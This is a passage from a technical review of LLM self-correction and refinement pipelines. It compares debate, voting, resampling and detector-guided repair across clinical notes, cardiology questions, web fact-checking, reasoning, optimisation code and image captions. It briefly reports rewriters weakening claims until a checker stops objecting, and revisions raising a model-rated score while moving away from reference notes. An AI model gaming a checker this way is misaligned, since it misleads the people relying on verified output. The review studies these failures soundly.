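*Debate or Vote* (2025) also found that voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. Its mathematical model offers an explanation. Let pₖ be a model's belief in the right answer after round k. If the models are alike and treat each other's answers as evidence, then

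E[pₖ₊₁ | pₖ] = pₖ.

According to one theory, another round of debate can change a model's belief in either direction, but on average it brings the model no closer to the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes this theory alongside another that gives conditions under which debate beats voting. Debate also beat voting in practice in *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o had to infer attributes that the input only implied. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%.

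Wan and colleagues did not compare their debating detector with a vote, which needs at least three models to avoid ties. A vote among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini would have shown how much the discussion itself contributed.

### Repeating the whole pipeline

A second pass can repair errors that the refiner introduced or failed to fix. It helps much less with errors that the detector missed, because a detector such as MiniCheck gives an unchanged sentence the same score every time.

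In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the first pass cut the errors from 200 to about 95, including 60 that the detector had missed. If the rates stay the same and the detector flags the same sentences again, a second pass removes only about 18 more errors, and the 60 missed errors remain. A different detector on the second pass might catch some of them.

The pipeline also needs a rule for when to stop. If it stops only when the detector flags nothing, a false alarm can keep the loop running, and the refiner may reword the correct sentence on every pass until it deletes the fact. A limit on the number of rounds prevents an endless loop, but the refiner may still delete the fact within those rounds.

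Letting the model decide when to retry is also unreliable. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested Reflexion, a method in which a model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all 300 of its first answers correct, so it never retried. The method scored fairly well for the compute it used, but only because it answered each problem once.

Huang and colleagues found that the effect of self-review depended on the stopping rule. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to the grade-school problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop it as soon as it was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction with this kind of stopping rule, which can't be used when the right answer is unknown.

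Another rule is to stop once the changes from each rewrite fall below a threshold. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) recommends this after finding that repeated rewriting of scientific prose makes large changes at first and only small ones later. The rule saves computation, but a stable text can still contain errors.

Repeated rewriting can also move a text away from its purpose while its score improves. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), 183 clinical notes went through several rounds of revision. A model's rating of completeness rose for 176 of them, but word overlap with the reference notes fell for 165. The rating rewarded listing every fact from the consultation, while the reference notes were selective. The paper recommends tracking a measure that no part of the pipeline optimizes.

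Small losses can also accumulate. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times. The notes gradually became less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail, but predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital stayed stable.

### Refining compared with fresh samples

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for repeated refinement. A model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites each solution, then critiques and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result. The table compares this method with a vote over eight unrefined solutions and with refinement that skips the critique.

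| Model and test | Vote, no refinement | Refined without critique | Refined with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

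The critique improved the results in every row of the table, but most of the gain came without it. The critique also used extra computation, and Bilal and colleagues did not test whether the same amount of other text would have helped as much.

Refinement made some individual solutions better and others worse. Answers changed most in the early rounds, and for some models and rounds, more changes were harmful than helpful. In one geometry problem with the answer 28°, one of the eight solutions was right after the second and third rounds but ended at 112° because the critique missed a new mistake in the fourth round. Five of the other solutions ended at 28°, so the vote was still right. A pipeline that refines a single summary can't use a vote to offset such a change.

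More rounds did not reliably help. With eight solutions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% on AMC after two, three, four and five rounds. AMC has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points.

The comparison with voting gave both methods eight starting solutions, but their computing budgets were not equal, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing eight solutions instead of one added 465 trillion operations, while the full refinement added 3,089 trillion.

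The large gain for the 1.5B model may also reflect a weak starting point. Mirzaei tested the instruction-tuned version of this model on 150 MATH500 questions, and a plain vote over eight answers per question scored 58.0%, the same as refinement. Huang and colleagues had warned about weak first prompts. In one writing task, self-correction appeared to help because the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When the first prompt included those instructions, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

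Bilal and colleagues ran the equal-budget test later in 2026, in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*. Their method revises a solution until a revision reproduces it exactly, then spends the remaining computation on a new solution. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics tests and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. The other methods that revised solutions scored lower. Adding a separate critique lowered the MATH500 score by 1.5 points and made no clear difference on the other tests, so the benefit the first paper found from critiques may not hold when methods use equal computation.

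Revising the first solutions added at most 2.5 points, while the new solutions added 3 to 6. Stopping earlier sometimes worked better. On OlympiadBench, stopping once a revision left the final answer unchanged was 2.2 points more accurate than waiting for an exact copy. Another method had no such stopping rule and kept revising with some randomness. It drifted severely, and its MATH500 accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as its budget grew.

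When revision corrected more answers than it made wrong, by a margin of at least 0.25% of revisions, the new method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points. When revision made more answers wrong than it corrected, voting won by an average of 8.7 points.

Mirzaei's tests of smaller models also favour fresh samples. In 36 comparisons using the same number of tokens, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With a 7B model, Self-Refine was still 3.6 and 6.3 points behind on the two tests. Larger models were better at choosing among answers, as the next table shows. Either the model picked the best of eight answers itself, or a program selected the most common answer among the same eight.

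| Model | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, count | MATH500, model picks | MATH500, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Results for small models are similar in programming. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better when they started afresh than when they were shown their own failed program. At 7 billion, the two methods performed about equally well, but starting afresh used less compute. About half of the possible improvement came within two attempts.

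These results do not transfer directly to summaries. Mirzaei points out that a majority vote needs answers a program can compare, and ten summaries of a meeting will have ten different wordings. The alternative is to write several summaries and have a detector or another model choose one. In Wan and colleagues' test, MiniCheck picked the faithful summary only 47% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset and the number of alternatives.

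Resampling is a stronger alternative to repair when the repair pipeline uses more large-model calls. The three-step pipeline with MiniCheck as detector needs about 126 such calls for 100 summaries. That is enough to generate little more than one new summary per document, so resampling is a weak alternative there. The multi-model recipe needs about 1,100 calls, enough for eleven new summaries per document. Wan and colleagues did not test whether the best of eleven would be as faithful as their recipe's output.

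## Correction in medicine, question answering, reasoning and images

A detector can check a summary against its source document, but the evidence differs in other tasks. A question may come without a document, a calculation step depends on the steps before it, and a caption describes an image. The table outlines seven correction systems from 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Detector | What the refiner receives | Main measure |
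|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | Doctors' notes | A medical term matcher or a prompted model | The summary with suspect words tagged | Errors counted by clinicians |
| Cardiology questions | Guideline passages | A small model that checks each claim | Refuted claims, each with a one-sentence reason | Errors found in a manual audit |
| General questions | Web search results | A probability model of claims and passages | False claims with evidence, and unverified claims to remove | Share of claims with support |
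| Optimisation models | The problem statement | A language model and fixed rules | Permitted edits and protected content | Wrong outputs repaired, right ones broken |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The problem and earlier steps | An answer key or the model itself | The steps before the first error | Wrong answers corrected |
| Image, audio and video descriptions | The image or recording | A comparison of separately extracted facts | The most doubtful facts | Unsupported content |
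| Aerial captions | The photograph | A fine-tuned model | The wrong words, with or without the image | Captions that name absent objects |

### Summaries of hospital notes

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, models wrote discharge instructions, which explain a hospital stay to the patient in plain language. The source document was the doctors' brief account of the stay.

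The researchers tested two detectors. One, MedCat, links medical terms in both texts to standard vocabularies and flags content the notes do not support. The other, a language model prompted with annotation guidelines, tags the shortest span that makes a statement wrong. The guidelines allow general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, so the model should not flag it as unsupported.

The refiner receives the tagged summary without reasons for the tags. Its prompt lets it keep tagged text that turns out to be accurate, an option missing from the three-step prompt of Wadhwa and colleagues. The prompt also instructs it to add important facts that the summary left out. Detection and rewriting repeat until the detector tags nothing or the loop reaches its limit.

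Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the errors. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unsupported by the notes | Contradicted by the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Direct refinement | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Refinement with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Refinement with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on clinicians' instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
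| Training on corrected summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Direct refinement removed most of the contradictions but added unsupported statements, and errors about medication rose from one to six. The request to add missing facts may partly explain these problems. The clinicians' relevance rating also rose, from 3.23 to 4.20, so the refiner probably added useful material along with the errors.

The last row comes from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The correction pipeline produces such pairs without human labels, because each original summary has a corrected version with fewer flagged errors. Direct preference optimisation, the method used here, minimises

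−log σ(β [log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the corrected summary and y⁻ is the original. p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a summary, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If training doubles the probability of the corrected summary and halves that of the original, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

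After this training, the model writes each summary in a single call, with no detector or refiner. Errors fell from 29 to 15, but only because the model made fewer unsupported statements. Contradictions stayed at eight, even though refinement with MedCat had cut them to one. Perhaps a model can learn to leave out doubtful details in general, while avoiding a contradiction requires it to read each set of notes correctly.

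Training on instructions written by clinicians nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians also use information outside the brief account, so their instructions may have taught the model to add details it had no source for.

These counts are so small that the first four rows are hard to tell apart. If errors occurred independently, chance would typically move a count of 25 by about five. The fall from 29 to 15 is about twice the variation expected by chance between two such counts, but the researchers reported only the better of two detectors for this training. According to a single clinician, the same training cut errors from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5, prompted without correction, made 36 errors.

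### Questions without a source document

When there is no source document, the pipeline has to retrieve its own evidence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into single claims. For each claim about the guidelines, a search retrieved five passages. GPT-4.1-mini then acted as both detector and critic, labelling the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable and giving a one-sentence reason. GPT-5.4 rewrote only the refuted claims, in up to three rounds.

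The test ran four ways of retrieving passages three times each, which gave 1,920 answers. In a manual audit of all 606 claims that the checker initially refuted, fewer than half (284) turned out to be real errors. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

The checker wrongly refuted under 2% of the claims that agreed with the guidelines, but half its flags were still wrong because real errors were rare.

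A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The checker may therefore have missed more errors than the 284 it caught. Their headline figure, that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, is probably too low because it counts only claims that the checker still refuted at the end.

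Of the refuted claims in those final answers, 49 were genuine errors, and correction had introduced 17 of them. Often the checker had rejected a correct claim and the rewriter had changed it in response. In other cases the rewriter weakened a claim until the checker no longer rejected it.

### How a failed search becomes an error

Suppose someone asks when the Elm Street library will close, without supplying the council minutes, and a model correctly answers 12 May. If the search finds only last year's notice of a closure in March, the checker may judge the answer false. This false alarm may lead the rewriter to replace the correct date with the old one.

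If the search finds nothing relevant, the result depends on how the pipeline treats unverifiable claims. The cardiology pipeline leaves them unchanged, so a wrong date would go uncorrected. A pipeline that deletes them would remove the date whether it was right or wrong.

Better retrieval helped somewhat. When Masimov and colleagues split the guidelines into smaller pieces, the number of real errors caught rose from 63 to 72. Restricting the search to the relevant guideline and section raised it to 78 and the share of correct flags to 50.6%. But that filter used the sections from which the questions had been written, and a real system may not have that information.

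Three runs together caught 71% to 80% of the known errors, compared with 36% to 41% for a single run. When GPT-5.4 checked the flagged claims against the same passages, it also refuted 234 of the 284 real errors but only 113 of the 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines. Rewriting only the claims that both models refuted would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 61% but leave 50 real errors uncorrected.

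Another option is to search more widely. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, argue that a single search engine has gaps, delays and ranking biases. Their system checks each claim in a news summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web.

### Weighing evidence from the web

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) combines conflicting search results in a graph. Each claim and each retrieved passage is a node that can be true or false, and a language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claims and the other passages. Every claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, which the method updates by combining the evidence in the graph. Claims that end above 0.5 count as true, those that end below it count as false, and those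 with no relevant evidence stay at 0.5 and count as unverified.

The refiner receives the false claims, all the passages connected to them, and an instruction to remove the unverified claims. It can therefore delete a correct statement if the search fails. The pipeline repeats as long as the share of supported claims improves and remains below a target.

The next table compares this method with prompting the model to correct an answer from its own knowledge. The first three result columns give the share of supported claims in 200 answers, half of which contain deliberately introduced errors. The last two give the share of 100 true claims whose meaning a judge model considered unchanged after correction.

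| Model | Original answers | Prompt only | FactCorrector | True claims kept, prompt only | True claims kept, FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 30% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 17% | 60% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 17% | 78% |

On the answers with errors, the simple prompt did almost as well. Those questions came from a public Reddit forum, so the models may have seen similar answers in training. The difference was much clearer on the true claims, which the simple prompt usually rewrote into different ones. Testing only on flawed answers would have missed this difference.

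The same method guides the corrections and scores them, which favours FactCorrector. A human check of 30 corrected answers showed weaker results. Before correction, the answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. The pipeline corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones and lost 27.7%. That is about 1.6 wrong claims corrected and 1.2 correct ones lost per answer, although a lost claim may have been omitted rather than made false.

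The method also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every claim with every passage. For ten claims and 30 passages, a language model has to make about 300 comparisons, plus any between passages. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters to make the corrections in one call. It improved the answers, but less than the full pipeline did.

### Reasoning that depends on earlier steps

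A wrong subtotal in a calculation, unlike a wrong date in a summary, affects every later line that uses it, so correcting only the subtotal leaves those lines wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the model restarts from just before the first error, as PaLM 2 did in the test by Tyen and colleagues, but it has to find the error itself.

The model writes its solution one step at a time, so each step has a clear number and boundary. A restart that kept only correct steps succeeded 2.7 times as often as one that still contained the original mistake.

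With numbered steps, 36% to 90% of the restarts were free of errors, depending on the model. When the same solution was written as continuous text and the model had to quote the faulty passage, the range was 17% to 67%. These percentages are approximate because the reference locations came from three Claude models, and all three agreed in only 68% of cases.

When an answer key identified the wrong answers, the method gained 15% to 31% across eight open models. It gained less when the models judged their own answers. They corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers but changed 3.9% of the initially right ones to wrong. At these rates, correction lowers accuracy if more than about 73% of the first answers are right. The models also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds.

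Passing the model's explanation of the error to the next attempt nearly doubled the gain for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, but smaller models struggled to use the explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues found the opposite on summaries, where critiques helped weaker models more. However, they gave their small models a detector and a critic trained on GPT-4's critiques, while the models here had to rely on their own judgement.

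### Repairing optimisation models

Optimisation models add another kind of dependency, between equations and code. A company might ask for the production plan with the highest profit, given its machines and materials. A language model turns that request into equations and then into code for a solver, a program that finds the best plan. In an example from *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the problem requires 5B ≥ 2A, but both the equations and the code have 5B ≤ 2A. Correcting only the equations would leave the code solving the wrong problem.

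OPT-Kraken first extracts the requirements and data from the problem statement, without using the equations or the code. One model call then compares all of these with each other, and a program checks that the quoted evidence exists. The system chooses the smallest repair that covers the error: changing only the code, changing part of the equations and the matching code, or rebuilding both.

For a local repair, the refiner receives a "contract" that lists the places it may edit, the intended change and the content it must preserve. The system accepts the result only if the code runs and passes a final audit for consistency with the problem. A rebuild is necessary when, for instance, the original equations lack a whole group of variables.

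Wu and colleagues tested OPT-Kraken on 801 outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, of which 44.8% were correct. The table also gives results for a version with one part simplified and for more general methods.

| Method | Wrong outputs repaired | Right outputs broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.9% | 0.6% | 64.9% |
| Simpler detection | 12.4% | 3.3% | 50.2% |
| Same type of repair for every error | 20.6% | 1.1% | 55.7% |
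| No contract for local edits | 24.4% | 1.1% | 57.8% |
| Single repair prompt | 21.3% | 0.3% | 56.4% |
| Single prompt with step-by-step checks | 25.6% | 2.8% | 57.7% |
| General diagnosis, repair and review | 26.7% | 8.4% | 55.8% |

Simplifying the detection component did the most harm, but that component also explains the error and gives the intended correction, so the comparison cannot separate the value of detection from that of critique.

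The last row shows that adding steps does not always help. General diagnosis, repair and review used about as many model calls and tokens as the full system, but performed slightly worse than a single prompt. It repaired more wrong outputs than the single prompt did, but it also broke about 30 right ones, compared with one for the single prompt.

OPT-Kraken cleared only 78.3% of the 359 correct outputs at the detection stage, yet it broke just two of them. A flag alone did not permit an edit, and the system kept the original if the new version failed the audit. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this protection can matter. With a single prompt, the model repaired 7.9% of its wrong outputs but broke 6.6% of its correct ones, so accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%. With OPT-Kraken, it broke none and reached 65.7% accuracy.

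The size of the necessary repair depended on the system that wrote the original. Local edits accounted for 69.9% of the successful repairs to DeepSeek's own outputs, while rebuilding accounted for 73.0% for OptiMUS-0.3 and 79.2% for SAC-Opt.

These scores are based only on the solver's answer, which can be right even when the equations are wrong. A manual review found four such cases among the 359 outputs scored as correct. One left out the requirement for a minimum number of large boxes, but the best plan included enough of them anyway.

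### Images, audio and video

A model that sees both an image and its caption when checking the caption may accept what the caption states. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a photograph shows a person wakeboarding, with no boat in view. A model asked to describe the photograph wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat. When asked to list separate facts, the same model described the rope without inventing a boat.

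Their system, TIGER, therefore extracts facts from the image before it has seen a caption, and extracts the caption's claims separately. It gives each claim a risk score,

r = (1 − s) + λc,

where s measures how well the image facts support the claim, c measures how strongly they conflict with it, and λ sets the weight of a conflict. Suppose a caption mentions three trucks and the image facts include two. If s is 0.7, c is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the risk is 0.6. The refiner receives the claims with the highest scores and corrects those parts of the caption.

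The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on ordinary photographs. The last column measures similarity in meaning to captions written by people.

| Feedback | Captions that mention an absent object | Similarity to human captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Written while viewing the image and caption | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Written from separately extracted facts | 7.0% | 0.603 |
| Facts ranked by risk | 5.0% | 0.643 |

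Ordinary self-correction made both measures worse. The rise from 7% to 8% is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, so the fall in similarity is stronger evidence of harm. Separating the facts removed the harm, and ranking them improved the results.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their explanation on 1,000 images that lacked an object often found in such scenes. Feedback written with the caption in view mentioned the absent object in 5% of cases, compared with 2% for TIGER's ranked facts. TIGER also reduced unsupported content in descriptions of audio and video. For each image, TIGER used 12 model calls and took about 199 seconds, roughly five times as long as writing the caption alone. Cutting the rounds of repair from five to three reduced the calls to eight and gave nearly the same result, with 5.5% of captions mentioning an absent object.

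### Captions for aerial photographs

Vehicles in drone photographs are small and easy to confuse. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) fine-tuned InternVL3-8B to list the wrong words in a caption. It scored 79.3 on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.0 and took more than five seconds per caption, while the fine-tuned model took 0.3 seconds.

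The refiner receives the caption and the listed words, without reasons, and in some runs also the image. Before correction, 47.9% of the captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Gemma 4 26B reduced this to 19.7% with the image and 19.5% without it.

The scores are nearly equal, but the captions differ. One caption described an auto-rickshaw as a car. Refiners given the image changed "car" to "auto-rickshaw", while text-only refiners deleted the car. For another photograph, one text-only refiner replaced "truck" with "vehicle", and another left the broken phrase "a parked next to a tree". The score does not penalise such vagueness or missing detail.

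Detection again limited the result. When GPT-5.2 received the words that people had marked as wrong, but not the image, 5.8% of its captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 19.1% when the detector marked the words. Adding the image to the human labels raised the figure from 5.8% to 11.7%, probably because a refiner that names a replacement can choose the wrong one.

In a human evaluation of 100 captions, annotators judged the rewrite more faithful than the original in 80% of cases and less faithful in 1%. The 80% is surprisingly high, since about half of the original captions in the full test set had no marked errors. The results show that the pipeline works, but Basak and colleagues did not test refinement without a detector, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on detection.

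### Where the cases agree and conflict

Pointing to specific errors usually worked better than asking for a general correction. It resulted in fewer errors in the hospital summaries and photograph captions, and OPT-Kraken repaired more outputs than any of the general prompts. FactCorrector is a partial exception, because a general prompt raised the share of supported claims almost as much, though it changed far more true claims. Flagging specific errors may therefore be most useful for protecting text that is already correct.

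The evidence is mixed on whether the detector has to be a separate model. In TIGER and OPT-Kraken, the same model wrote and checked the output, but it extracted the evidence without seeing what it had written. In the cardiology pipeline, a separate model did the checking and still caused much of the damage. Independent evidence may matter more than an independent model, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

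The evidence on critiques is also mixed. Tagged or listed words were enough to improve the hospital summaries and aerial captions, perhaps because the refiner could look at the notes or image itself, or delete the words. Neither study tested whether adding a reason would help more. OPT-Kraken, however, benefited from precise instructions, since it repaired fewer outputs without the contract.

A reason can also make a false alarm more harmful, because it gives the refiner a specific change to make to text that was already correct, as in the cardiology pipeline. The hospital prompt lets the refiner keep wrongly tagged text, which might limit this harm, but the researchers did not measure how often the refiner did so.
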